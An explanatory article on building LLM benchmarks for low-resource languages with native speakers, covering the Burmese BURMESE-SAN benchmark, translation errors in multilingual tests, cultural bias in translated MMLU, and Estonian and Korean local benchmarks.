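# Building LLM benchmarks with native speakers in low-resource languages

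## What a native-speaker-curated benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to score a language model. In a native-speaker-curated benchmark, native speakers of the language being tested wrote, translated or corrected the items and checked them before release. Large language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it in English, and most benchmarks are in English too. Testing how well a model works in Burmese, Icelandic or Swahili therefore requires items in that language. The easiest way to produce them is to run an English benchmark through a translation program, while curation by native speakers takes more work.

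### The parts of an item

Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026), in *BURMESE-SAN*, put together a benchmark of this kind for Burmese, with 3,920 items in seven tasks. One of the tasks is reading comprehension. In English translation, one of its items looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | Read the passage and the question, and choose one of the four answers on the basis of the passage. Reply only with the word "Answer" and your letter: က, ခ, ဂ or ဃ. |
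| Context | Comets may have brought water to Earth, along with organic matter that can form proteins and support life. Scientists want to understand how planets formed, the Earth above all. Comets struck it long ago. |
| Question | What do scientists want to find out? |
| Options | က: when the Earth and comets collided; ခ: how proteins form; ဂ: the nature of organic matter; ဃ: how the Earth came into being |
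| Answer key | ဃ |

The model receives everything except the answer key, all in Burmese. Every item in the task uses the same prompt template with its own context, question and options. The scorer then compares the letter in the model's reply with the key.

The wrong options matter as much as the right one. Collisions, proteins and organic matter all occur in the passage, so a model gains nothing by just looking for familiar words. Aung and colleagues took the item from an older benchmark with English originals and had native speakers translate it afresh. Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) made that older benchmark, and in *The Belebele Benchmark* they explain the principle with a passage about insects. The question is what an insect gains by folding back its wings. The passage mentions food, mates and flight, but it connects folded wings only with places to hide, and a reader has to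 understand three sentences to rule out the other options. As a check, they trained a crude program that used only which words occurred in each text. It answered 28% of the 900 questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options.

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The Burmese reading task has 120 items, so a model with 102 correct answers has an accuracy of 85%, and a model that guesses will get about 30 right, or 25%. A model can score below the guessing rate because a reply in the wrong format usually counts as a wrong answer. Published figures are not always raw accuracies. Aung and colleagues rescale theirs to allow for guessing. The usual formula sets chance at 0 and a perfect result at 100, so the model with 85% gets (85 − 25) ÷ (100 − 25), or 80 points.

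### Many speakers, little text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, few language tools and few existing datasets, regardless of how many people speak it. Burmese, the official language of Myanmar, has some 43 to 45 million speakers, yet Aung and colleagues class it as under-resourced, and the earlier South-East Asian test suites they reviewed mostly left it out. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but by October 2025 it had two public leaderboards ranking models on Icelandic tests, according to *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026).

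A language can have many speakers but little text for training a model, because models learn from text that a program can collect, and most conversation leaves none. According to the World Bank's August 2026 note *How well does AI speak your language?*, English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses. Languages of low- and middle-income countries are scarce online even where they have hundreds of millions of speakers.

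Some existing Burmese text is hard to use. Part of it is in Zawgyi, an encoding outside the Unicode standard, so a program may fail to recognise an ordinary word. Formal and informal Burmese differ in vocabulary and structure, and writers mix them. Few people follow the official dictionary of technical terms. Even so, Standard Burmese has more resources than the other languages of Myanmar, which has around 100 languages and dialects.

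The scarcity of Burmese text hurts both the model being tested and the translation program that might otherwise be used to create the test, because each has less to learn from.

### How items come into being

In native authoring, speakers write items in their own language, without an English original. The wording is natural and the subjects can be local. *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) cites a Bengali question about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts rarely mention. However, benchmark builders have to find and train writers for every language. Each language also ends up with different questions, so scores of 70% in Bengali and 75% in Finnish are not directly comparable.

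Human translation keeps the items the same in every language. But translators tend to preserve the word order of the source and to write more formally than they otherwise would, which produces translationese that native speakers find unnatural. A single word choice can also make the answer key wrong. *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018) tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, and its answer keys were copied from the English. In one English pair, "upright" followed from "standing". The Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which contradicts "standing", but the key still marked the second sentence as following from the first.

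Post-editing means that a person corrects a machine's draft. This saves labour, but the editor can miss errors that read smoothly. Bandarkar and colleagues state that their benchmark involved no machine translation. In its Icelandic version, however, Ingimundarson and colleagues found a question whose correct answer, "Turkey", had been translated as *kalkúnn*, the bird, although the other options were all countries or similar entities. They conclude that the translators used machine translation for at least part of the work.

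Unchecked machine translation is the cheapest way to produce thousands of test items in dozens of languages, and nobody has to read them. The model that translated one science test into Icelandic had apparently been instructed to replace foreign names with ones that suit local readers. It changed Louis Pasteur to Louis Guðmundsson in a question about Pasteur's treatment of milk.

A model can also generate items, for instance from Wikipedia articles in the target language. This removes the dependence on English originals, but the questions may make no sense. One Icelandic item, drawn from an article on the philosopher Salvör Nordal, asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal, but nobody of that name appears in the article. When native speakers review such drafts, they discard most of them. Two of the groups that contributed to *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge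 in more than 100 languages, reported keeping 14.6% and 22.0% of their model-written drafts.

A native-speaker-curated benchmark therefore differs from a machine-made one because humans correct and check it. Who or what produced the first draft does not matter much. A single benchmark can also contain both kinds of data. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) covers 42 languages, including 14 with professional translation and post-editing, 11 with crowdsourced translations and 16 with machine translation; the remaining one is English. To interpret a score in Yoruba or Telugu, a reader has to look up which group the language belongs to.

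### How translated English became the norm

This practice is recent, and the models in the early papers are obsolete, but the reasons researchers gave for the practice still apply.

In 2018 Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 English sentence pairs and paid professional translators to translate them into fourteen other languages, including Swahili and Urdu. They chose translation over writing new items in each language because it kept the content as similar as possible across languages and let them use English writers they already trusted. They acknowledged that a translated test cannot capture cultural differences. To check whether the answer labels were still correct after translation, they had two bilingual annotators label 100 examples each in English and in French. The annotators chose the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones. This result is reassuring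 for French but is weak evidence for Swahili or Urdu, where translators and checkers are harder to find.

Clark and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020, in eleven languages. They showed writers the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article, only to give them ideas, and had them write a question they wanted answered but couldn't answer themselves. For example, a writer who has just read that an apple is a fruit might ask what illness Steve Jobs died of. A web search then found an article, and annotators marked the answer in it if there was one. Because the writers had not seen the answer, they could not copy its wording, which leaves fewer verbal clues that models can use.

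Native authoring did not become the norm. MMLU, an English collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, became one of the most widely used tests of general knowledge, and developers who needed a multilingual score machine-translated it. Even a perfect translation keeps the cultural and regional focus of the original questions. Singh and colleagues later had annotators examine 2,850 MMLU questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe.

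In 2023 Bandarkar and colleagues extended human translation to 122 language variants, again from English originals so that scores would be comparable. But they warned that translationese might keep scores in other languages from being directly comparable with English ones, which weakens the main argument for translating.

By 2025 nearly all prominent multilingual benchmarks were still translations of English datasets, according to *Global PIQA*. Its more than 350 contributors, from over 65 countries, built a benchmark with two parts. The first tests how well a model copes with life in a particular place. It has 100 items in each of 136 language varieties, and speakers wrote almost all of them directly in their own language. The second part is for comparing languages, and it has 103 questions that were chosen to depend as little as possible on local custom and translated into 131 varieties.

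### Rainfall in Nevada

In psychological testing, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An item can be correct and well translated and still not measure what it is supposed to.

Icelandic leaderboard operators use a machine translation of ARC-Challenge, a set of American grade-school science questions. One question asks what causes low precipitation in Nevada. The Sierra Nevada keeps much of the Pacific's moisture from reaching the state, according to the *Nevada State Climate Summary 2022* (2022). An American child may well have heard this at school, but Ingimundarson and colleagues doubt that the question has any cultural or educational relevance in Iceland.

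A model that answers correctly in Icelandic may have understood the Icelandic, or it may have picked out the word "Nevada" and relied on what it had learned from English text. If it answers wrongly, its Icelandic may be poor, or it may know too little about American mountains, as many fluent Icelanders do. The score does not distinguish between these cases, so it cannot by itself show whether the model is good or bad at Icelandic.

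The question can still be useful. Dry land behind a mountain range is ordinary physical geography, so the question is a reasonable test of whether a model can use in Icelandic what it learned in English. An item's validity depends on the conclusion a researcher wants to draw from it. The Burmese item about comets is more clearly valid as a test of reading, because the passage contains everything needed to answer it.

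### Who relies on the scores

Model developers publish benchmark scores in their technical reports and use them to decide what to improve. Leaderboards use them to rank models. A ministry or company that wants a model for Burmese-speaking users but cannot test one itself may have little other evidence for choosing one. Researchers use benchmark scores to measure how unevenly models serve different languages. In the parallel part of *Global PIQA*, even the best commercial model had a gap of 68 percentage points between its best and worst languages.

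A bad benchmark can mislead these people by underrating or overrating a model. If the items are garbled, a competent model loses points on questions that no native speaker would have asked. If they are full of American knowledge and English phrasing, they favour models that have learned mainly from English, and a buyer may choose a system that passes the translated exam but misunderstands its users. The choice of questions can also change how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models and, compared with the full annotated sample, counted an average of 5.7 changes of rank on the culture-dependent questions alone and 3.4 on the remaining questions.

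Ingimundarson and colleagues worry most that a model tuned to a flawed test may learn the test's unnatural constructions. The danger is greater in a small language, because there is less genuine text to counteract them, and developers who do not speak the language may never notice.

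## A worked example: building a Burmese benchmark

Thura Aung and colleagues released BURMESE-SAN (*san* means "standard" in Burmese) in February 2026. Earlier regional suites had mostly left Burmese out for lack of usable datasets. Aung, of King Mongkut's Institute of Technology Ladkrabang in Thailand, worked with three co-authors at AI Singapore, a national research programme, during a research internship there. Native speakers took part at every stage, from choosing the tasks to the final proofreading.

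BURMESE-SAN is the Burmese part of SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's suite of tests for South-East Asian languages. The original suite, described in *SEA-HELM* (2025), covered Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Filipino. Much of the Burmese benchmark's design came from this existing suite. Native speakers translated the suite's prompt templates, and the scores appear on the same public leaderboard.

### Seven tasks and 3,920 items

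| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Origin of the Burmese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answer a multiple-choice question about a passage | 120 | Existing translation, replaced with a new one |
| Sentiment analysis | Label a text positive, negative or neutral | 600 | Written in Burmese, spelling corrected |
| Toxicity detection | Label a text clean or hate speech | 400 | Written in Burmese, spelling kept |
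| Causal reasoning | Choose the likelier cause or effect of an event | 400 | Newly translated from English |
| Natural language inference | Decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 600 | Existing translation, kept |
| Summarisation | Sum up a news article in one or two sentences | 100 | Existing translation, replaced with a new one |
| Machine translation | Translate between English and Burmese, 850 items each way | 1,700 | Existing translation, replaced with a new one |

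The work each task needed depended on what already existed in Burmese. For sentiment and toxicity, other researchers had collected comments by Burmese speakers, with slang and insults that no translation could have supplied. For inference, Htet and Dras had published a Burmese version of XNLI in 2025 and already corrected its translation errors, so the team used their text.

The reading passages, news articles and sentences for translation existed in Burmese too, but Aung and colleagues judged them too poor to keep. They found mistranslations, questions whose intent was unclear, and news summaries that were inaccurate or left out the main information. The causal reasoning items had no Burmese version and come from Balanced COPA, an English collection of small everyday situations. In one item, the sound on a person's computer does not work, and the model has to choose whether the more likely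 effect is that the person installed new loudspeakers or that they lost all their data.

Only the 1,000 sentiment and toxicity items, about a quarter of the 3,920 total, were originally written in Burmese. The team classifies the rest as derived from English originals. Some of these keep a foreign setting, such as a translation item about a tennis player who lost to Raonic in Brisbane. BURMESE-SAN therefore tests the Burmese language much more than knowledge of life in Myanmar.

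### Sampling and filtering

The team drew a random sample from each source and kept texts of 20 to 3,000 characters. They also balanced the answer labels. Sentiment analysis, for example, has 200 items for each of its three labels. Without this balance, a model could do well by always giving the most common answer.

Native speakers then removed duplicates, unclear texts and unnatural writing. In the sentiment and toxicity data, they also removed sentences whose meaning depended on missing context. Real comments are often ambiguous in this way, so the filter probably makes the test somewhat easier than classifying everyday comments.

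For inference, they checked that the two sentences had the relation given in the answer key. In one pair that passed, labeled "contradiction", the first sentence is part of an appeal for money (if everyone who received this letter gave only 18 dollars). The second tells everyone who received the letter not to donate, because it is a scam.

### Translation and ratings

The team first tried translating the causal items with Google Translate. It translated idioms word for word, picked wrong words and sometimes reversed the meaning, so a bilingual native speaker translated the items by hand. In *Batayan*, a Filipino benchmark from the same group, Montalan, Layacan and colleagues (2025) had to replace an idiom from the same English collection, "The criminal turned himself in", with a plain Filipino sentence meaning that the criminal surrendered.

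Three native speakers then compared the Burmese with the English in the four tasks that had new translations. They answered "agree" or "disagree" on each of these criteria:

- **Completeness:** the translation keeps all the information in the original.
- **Fluency:** the Burmese is grammatical and natural.
- **Sensibility:** the text makes sense in its context.
- **Faithfulness**, for machine translation: the meaning is the same as in the original.
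- **Relevance** and **coherence**, for summaries: the summary contains only the most important content and is easy to follow.

The instructions to the reviewers include the English sentence "Assist doctors while providing patient care" with four Burmese versions. Reviewers could accept a version that split it into two sentences and one that mentioned the patients first. They could also accept one with faulty grammar, because a reader would still understand who was helping whom. They had to reject the fourth, which was grammatical but meant "while caring for doctors, help patients", an error they could catch only by comparing it with the English.

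If any of the three disagreed on any criterion, native speakers revised the item. A yes-or-no rating gives a simple rule for deciding which items to revise, but it does not record how serious a fault is.

### Misspellings and labels

The team next turned to the sentiment and toxicity data, which came from ordinary writers and contained common mistakes. Their guide lists nine kinds of spelling error. Some writers had typed characters in the wrong order, used the old Zawgyi encoding, or chosen a spelling that sounds the same as the correct one. Writers also shorten words deliberately. They may type the digit 6 for the syllable *chauk*, which is also the word for six, much as English speakers write "gr8".

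Native speakers corrected the spelling in the sentiment data so that typing errors would not affect a test of whether a model recognises an opinion. They left distorted spellings in the toxicity data. People often disguise insults this way to get past automatic filters, so recognising the disguised forms is part of what the task is supposed to test. In both tasks the team kept sentences that mix Burmese and English, since people in Myanmar write that way on social media.

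Native speakers also checked the labels and changed them only where necessary. Aung and colleagues report 99.11% mean joint agreement on the quality ratings. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, between the original and verified labels: 0.948 for sentiment and 0.985 for toxicity.

Some labels remain debatable. One published sentiment example means roughly "The product is good, because it came with a gift as well". Its label is "neutral", although many readers would call it positive.

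### Final revision

In the last step, native speakers reread all the text and adjusted grammar, punctuation and style without changing the meaning. They also revised one another's work, because competent translators often disagreed. For "theoretical physics", one translator used a word borrowed from the English "theory" and another used a Burmese term. They spelled Beijing in two ways, with an initial *b* or *p*. They also translated "Computer science is a branch of science" into both formal and conversational Burmese.

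All of these versions are acceptable, but a benchmark that switches between them at random adds difficulty unrelated to the task. In machine translation, the scorer may also penalise a model for using the other acceptable word.

### Two choices the Filipino team made differently

*Batayan* has 3,800 test items in eight tasks. Seven of the tasks are also in BURMESE-SAN, and the eighth is judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The annotators were the authors, native speakers aged 21 to 30 who worked in teams of three. They sampled five times as many items as they needed, so they could discard bad ones and repair items only when too few good ones were left.

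For both sentiment and toxicity, Montalan and colleagues used tweets about Philippine elections and kept the misspellings. They reasoned that irregular spelling is part of how Filipinos write online, and checked only that native readers could still understand it. Both decisions are defensible, because the Burmese version isolates a model's ability to recognize opinions, while the Filipino one is closer to how a model would perform on real posts. But the two sentiment scores appear on one leaderboard even though they measure slightly different abilities.

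The teams also handled news summaries differently. Both started from XL-Sum, a collection of news articles with summaries. Earlier research had found that many of these summaries contain errors or facts that are not in the article, so Montalan and colleagues wrote new ones using only information taken directly from the text. The Burmese team translated and revised the existing material. In their published example, about the reopening of the American embassy in Havana, the summary says the embassy had been closed for more than 54 years. The accompanying article mentions 1961 but neither the figure 54 nor the current year. A model that relies only on the article cannot produce that detail, and it loses points for leaving it out. The Filipino approach takes more writing time, but it seems better for a test of summarising.

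### Results for the models of 2025

Aung and colleagues tested models released up to 2025, running each one eight times and averaging its scores. The table gives four of these averages, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen 3 235B Thinking | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 72.4 | 66.5 | 66.4 | 48.1 |
| Question answering | 85.5 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 69.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 45.6 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 47.1 |
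| Toxicity detection | 68.7 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 50.0 |
| Causal reasoning | 85.8 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 57.1 |
| Inference | 67.6 | 43.6 | 51.5 | 53.8 |
| Summarisation | 24.2 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 13.2 |
| Machine translation | 90.2 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 79.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall. The team reported a gap of 17.67 points between the best commercial model and the best open-weight model, one that anyone can download. That comparison leaves out models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Including Qwen 3 235B Thinking, an open-weight model of this kind, shrinks the gap to about 6 points.

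Larger models did not always score higher. Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, scored 43.9, less than Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Newer models were usually better. OpenAI's score rose from 51.6 with GPT-4o to 66.5 with GPT-5. Extra training on South-East Asian languages greatly improved some models but not all. AI Singapore's SEA-LION version of Llama with 70 billion parameters scored 38.2, compared with 19.9 for Llama 3.1 of the same size, but its version of Gemma 3 27B did slightly worse than the original. Tests by outsiders are valuable because AI Singapore both maintains the leaderboard and enters its own models on it.

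No model in the study scored above 31 on summarisation, but these scores understate the quality of the summaries. The team used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of its word sequence a summary shares with the reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score.

The sentiment scores are harder to explain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far ahead of Gemma 3 27B in causal reasoning but slightly behind it in sentiment, and no model scored above 51 on sentiment. With three labels, a score of 51 means that about two thirds of the answers were correct. If strong and weak models score about the same, the answer keys may be part of the reason, as the comment about the gift suggests.

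A few figures should be read with caution. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 87.5 in translation but 0 in question answering and inference, which suggests a problem with answer formats. The row for Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have its numbers in the wrong columns. The overall score is not the average of the seven tasks, since GPT-5's task scores average only 59.3. The overall score most likely includes other tests from the SEA-HELM suite.

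### The leaderboard in September 2026

SEA-HELM gives every task the same weight within its category, every category the same weight within its language, and every language the same weight in the regional score, regardless of the number of items (AI Singapore, 2025). If summarisation and machine translation are the two tasks in the text-generation category, the 100 summaries count as much as the 1,700 translations.

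*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's report on its newest models, gives leaderboard scores from 15 September 2026 for five models. The suite now covers seven languages, with Malay and Burmese added. The Burmese score is the plain average of seven categories: language understanding, reasoning, text generation, safety, culture, knowledge and following instructions. BURMESE-SAN has no tasks for the last three. The suite tests culture in Burmese with *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference test about local customs and objects, which had two or three annotators from Myanmar at each stage. It covers some of the local knowledge missing from the translated tasks.

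| Model | Burmese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | 3.2 | 65.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 3.8 | 64.3 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | 10.6 | 65.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | 5.0 | 70.8 |
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | 31.4 | 73.1 |

Burmese was the weakest of the seven languages for all five models. The SEA-LION models are Nvidia's Nemotron models trained further on regional data. That training raised the larger model's Burmese score from 5.0 to 31.4. AI Singapore attributes part of the remaining weakness to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Nemotron's tokenizer handles several South-East Asian scripts inefficiently, and more training text can't fully make up for that.

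These five models do not include the strongest commercial ones, and the suite has gained new tests since February, so the 31.4 should not be compared with Gemini's earlier 72.4. *DeepSEA* (2026), a separate benchmark from October, better shows what newer commercial models can do. Gemini 3 Flash scored above 92% in mathematics and above 83% in science in all 12 languages tested, including Burmese. Yet Burmese, Khmer and Lao had the lowest scores in question answering and summarisation, which depend more on the language itself.

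### Limits of the Burmese benchmark

The annotators were mainly university students aged 18 to 25, most of them in international programmes in Thailand. They knew Burmese and English well, as translators must, but people who study in English every day may accept English-sounding Burmese that an older speaker in Mandalay would find odd. The team had no older group to compare them with.

The benchmark covers only Standard Burmese, so a high score is no evidence that a model understands speakers of other varieties, such as Rakhine, Dawei and Intha. All the prompt templates are in formal written Burmese, although many of the items are conversational. The team chose formal wording to make the instructions clear and consistent, but they note that models may perform differently when the instructions are informal, as they often would be in a chat.

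The question-answering set has only 120 questions, so each one changes a model's accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, and a lead of a few points may be due to chance.

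## Choosing tasks and source material

The Burmese team based much of its design on an existing regional suite. A team without one has to choose its own tasks, and deciding what the score should represent before looking at any data saves work.

### From purpose to tasks

A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients needs to know how well a model answers the questions patients send, in the words they use. A laboratory that trains models needs a score that rises as the model gets better at the language, and a researcher comparing languages needs questions that mean the same in each of them. One test will rarely serve all these users, so a team should write down the claim it wants the score to support and drop any task that isn't relevant to it.

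Real requests are a good guide to what users need. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, sorted 10,000 chatbot requests in each of six languages. Writing tasks made up 30–45% of the requests in every language. Yet two thirds of the 2,024 benchmark papers they reviewed tested only tasks such as classification and multiple choice, which a program can score easily. The requests came from research platforms and from languages with plenty of text, such as French and Russian, so speakers of a low-resource language such as Yoruba may ask for different things.

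A Korean leaderboard had a similar mismatch, with scores on academic tests rising faster than the models' practical usefulness. *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2025) replaced all the original tests, most of them translated, with tasks closer to real use and added four native Korean benchmarks.

Next, the team lists existing datasets and checks their licences, their origin and a sample of their items. Reuse can save a great deal of work. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) draws 39.8% of its 197,243 exam questions from published benchmarks. New work should go to tasks that existing datasets don't cover. In Icelandic, where benchmarks already overlap, another translated science test would add little.

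The team also has to decide which countries, dialects and registers the benchmark will cover. Many languages are spoken in several countries, and the right answer to a question about the voting age depends on the country. Son, Lee and colleagues (2025) found 23 questions that refer to Korea only as "our country" in *KMMLU*, their benchmark of 35,030 Korean exam questions. Naming the country in the prompt template would remove the ambiguity. Register matters too, because exam questions are in formal language but patients' messages usually are not. If the team wants to make a claim about each dialect, it needs enough items in each one.

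The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference in scores that matters to the users. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, its score will usually fall within 9 percentage points of that on 100 items, 6 points on 250, 4 points on 500 and 3 points on 1,000. But testing GPT-4o on all of INCLUDE cost more than $1,000, so Romanou and colleagues also released two subsets, with at most 550 and 250 questions per language.

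A much smaller set of questions can produce nearly the same ranking of models. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cut KMMLU to 2,587 questions by keeping only difficult exams, repairing or removing faulty items, and discarding questions that at least four of seven small models could answer. The Spearman correlation between the two versions' rankings was 0.995, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Discarding easy questions is riskier in a language that models handle badly, because most models might then score close to guessing.

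### Parallel or local items

The main choice is between parallel items, which are the same in every language, and local items, which come from the place where people speak the language. Parallel items are right for measuring gaps between languages, but they reflect the culture they were first written in. They work best with content that depends little on culture, such as arithmetic or reading passages that contain their own answers. Local items are right for choosing a model for one country. All the candidate models answer the same questions, so it does not matter whether an Estonian test is harder than a Korean one.

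A team that wants to know why a model fails should include both local questions and questions that are the same across languages. *Global PIQA* did this with two separate sets of questions. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) instead took more than 220,000 local questions in 91 languages and used GPT-5.5 to translate each into English. A model that answers only the English version correctly probably has the knowledge but struggles with the language, while a model that gets both versions wrong may lack the knowledge.

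The table shows average percentage accuracy on all questions and on "region-embedded" questions, which cover topics documented mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and minor historical figures.

| Model | All, original language | All, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
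| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.6 | 62.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

Llama 3.1 8B scores 12 points higher when the questions are in English, so its weaker grasp of the local language is clearly lowering its score. Gemini scores 8.5 points lower in English. It may recall local facts more easily in the local language, or the machine translation may have mistranslated names and terms that the questions depend on. Human translations of a few hundred questions would help to tell these explanations apart.

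The labels are approximate too. GPT-5.5 assigned the knowledge types, and human annotators agreed with it on 76% of a sample (Cohen's kappa 0.676).

### The culture labels in Global MMLU

Global MMLU is the best-known attempt to measure how much translated exams depend on cultural knowledge. Singh and colleagues sampled 50 questions from each MMLU subject. At least three of their 200 annotators read each question in the original English and tagged any cultural, regional or dialect knowledge it required. If half or more of them chose the same tag, the question counted as culturally sensitive. This gave 792 culturally sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 culturally agnostic ones (72%).

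The model rankings shifted more on the sensitive questions, with 5.7 changes of rank totalling 7.3 places, than on the agnostic ones, with 3.4 changes totalling 3.7 places. In both cases, the typical move was one or two places.

Part of this difference would appear even if the labels meant nothing. The agnostic questions make up most of the full sample, so a ranking based on them will naturally resemble the full ranking. A random 28% of the questions would also reorder the models more than the other 72%. The groups cover different subjects as well:

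| Subject group | All questions | Culturally sensitive | Culturally agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 33.3% | 2.9% | 45.0% |
| Humanities | 22.8% | 55.8% | 10.1% |
| Social sciences | 21.1% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Medicine | 12.3% | 2.4% | 16.1% |
| Business | 7.0% | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Other | 3.5% | 8.1% | 1.8% |

A model that is good at history and weak at mathematics would rise in the ranking on culturally sensitive questions, regardless of how much it knew about American culture. Comparing culturally sensitive and agnostic questions within the same subject would be a fairer test.

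The effect also varied by language. In high-resource languages, an average of 6.8 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.3 on the agnostic ones. In low-resource languages, the averages were 3.7 and 3.3, but the models that changed rank moved further on the sensitive questions.

The labels show that a translated MMLU partly tests Western, especially American, knowledge, and that the mix of questions affects how models rank. They do not show that a translated exam picks the wrong model for local users, because every question came from the English MMLU, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they added none about other cultures. Testing that claim requires a local exam and some measure of what local users prefer.

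### Seven tasks for Estonian

Estonian has about a million native speakers. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) uses only local sources and no machine translation. Three of its seven datasets already existed.

| Task | Source | Items |
|---|---|---|
| School exams | National exams from 2003 to 2024, in seven subjects | 1,614 |
| Trivia | Cards from an Estonian quiz board game | 800 |
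| Declension | 200 adjective–noun pairs, each in seven forms | 1,400 |
| Word meanings | Definitions from a national dictionary database | 1,000 |
| Grammar correction | Sentences by native and non-native students | 3,731 |
| News summaries | Public radio stories with human-written summaries | 523 |
| Speaker names | Transcripts of a radio news programme | Not reported |

The selection covers knowledge, grammar, vocabulary and work with long texts, and most of the answer keys already existed or took little work to produce. The key for the declension task came from a program that generates Estonian word forms. A translated English test could hardly have included this task, since English has nothing like the 14 cases of Estonian nouns.

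Scores for declension and word meanings had a correlation of 0.98 across models, but keeping both tasks is useful for evaluating models that developers have adapted to the language. GPT-4o Mini and a small Llama model with extra Estonian training both found 33% of the words, but the Llama model inflected 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-4o Mini.

Lillepalu and Alumäe also checked the tasks against human opinion by asking raters to compare anonymous answers that 12 models gave to 57 open questions. Exam scores agreed best with the ratings (correlation 0.86), and news summary scores agreed least (0.44). The summaries have the same scoring problem as in Burmese. Of the 57 questions, 47 were translated from an English set, so the human ratings were not based entirely on local questions.

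### Does a local exam match human rankings better?

Lillepalu and Alumäe support local tests by citing the Korean benchmark KMMLU. They write that its correlation of 0.94 with human rankings "greatly exceeds" the 0.86 of a translated MMLU. The figures come from a short comparison by Son and colleagues, who collected 3,253 votes from a Korean website where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. They used the votes to rank models, then compared that ranking with the rankings from the two tests.

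Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Son and colleagues do not state n, but they report that turning one ranking into the other took 3 edits for KMMLU and 8 for the translated test, which implies at least 8 models.

If there were ten models, a correlation of 0.94 could mean that five pairs of neighbours had swapped places (Σd² = 10). Moving one more model by three ranks would add about 12 to the sum and lower the correlation to 0.87. A single model could therefore account for nearly the whole difference, so "greatly exceeds" is too strong.

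The two tests differ in subject, difficulty and wording as well as origin. KMMLU draws heavily on engineering and trade licence exams, and its test set consists of the questions that human candidates found hardest. Two of the researchers judged the Korean natural in 98.4% of a KMMLU sample, against 86.1% of a sample from an MMLU translated by GPT-4. The correlations cannot separate the effects of wording, subject and difficulty.

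Wu and colleagues provide a larger test of the same idea, with 30 models. They compared benchmark rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena, an international website of the same kind. These are the results for Chinese:

| Test | Origin of the Chinese text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, school mathematics | Translated | 0.855 |
| ARC, school science | Machine-translated | 0.818 |
| CMMLU, Chinese exams | Local | 0.682 |
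| Global MMLU, general exams | Professionally translated | 0.487 |
| MMLU, general exams | Machine-translated | 0.473 |
| XNLI, inference | Translated | 0.233 |

The local exam again did better than translations of a comparable American one, and by a wider margin than in Korean. But two translated tests did better than the local exam, including ARC, which contains the question about rain in Nevada. So what a test measures seems to matter at least as much as where it comes from.

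The Korean finding therefore holds in one other language, for one type of test. Korean and Chinese both have a lot of digital text, and the Estonian study had no translated exam for comparison. For low-resource languages, the content of the questions is a stronger reason to use local exams than these correlations are.

### Exams as source material

School and licensing exams are useful sources because professionals have already written the questions and answer keys. For INCLUDE, native speakers helped find 1,926 exams in 44 languages, from school tests to driving licences. They checked the extracted text against the originals, removed questions that needed a picture or table, and made sure reading questions came with their passages.

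Local exams do not always test local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues counted 34.4% of the exam questions as coming from subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the answer is the same everywhere.

Exams also have pass marks, which are easier for a non-specialist to interpret than an accuracy figure. For most of the 14 Korean professional licences that Hong and colleagues used, a candidate needs 60% overall and at least 40% in each subject to pass. OpenAI's o1 had slightly higher accuracy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, but o1 passed 10 exams and Claude passed 12.

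Three other models scored above 85% on the pharmacists' exam but still failed because they scored too low on the Korean law section. Hong and colleagues compared these exams with a translated MMLU and found similar scores in medicine but a much larger gap in law. Translated questions may therefore be adequate for anatomy, but law needs local ones. A profession such as pharmacy can require both kinds of question.

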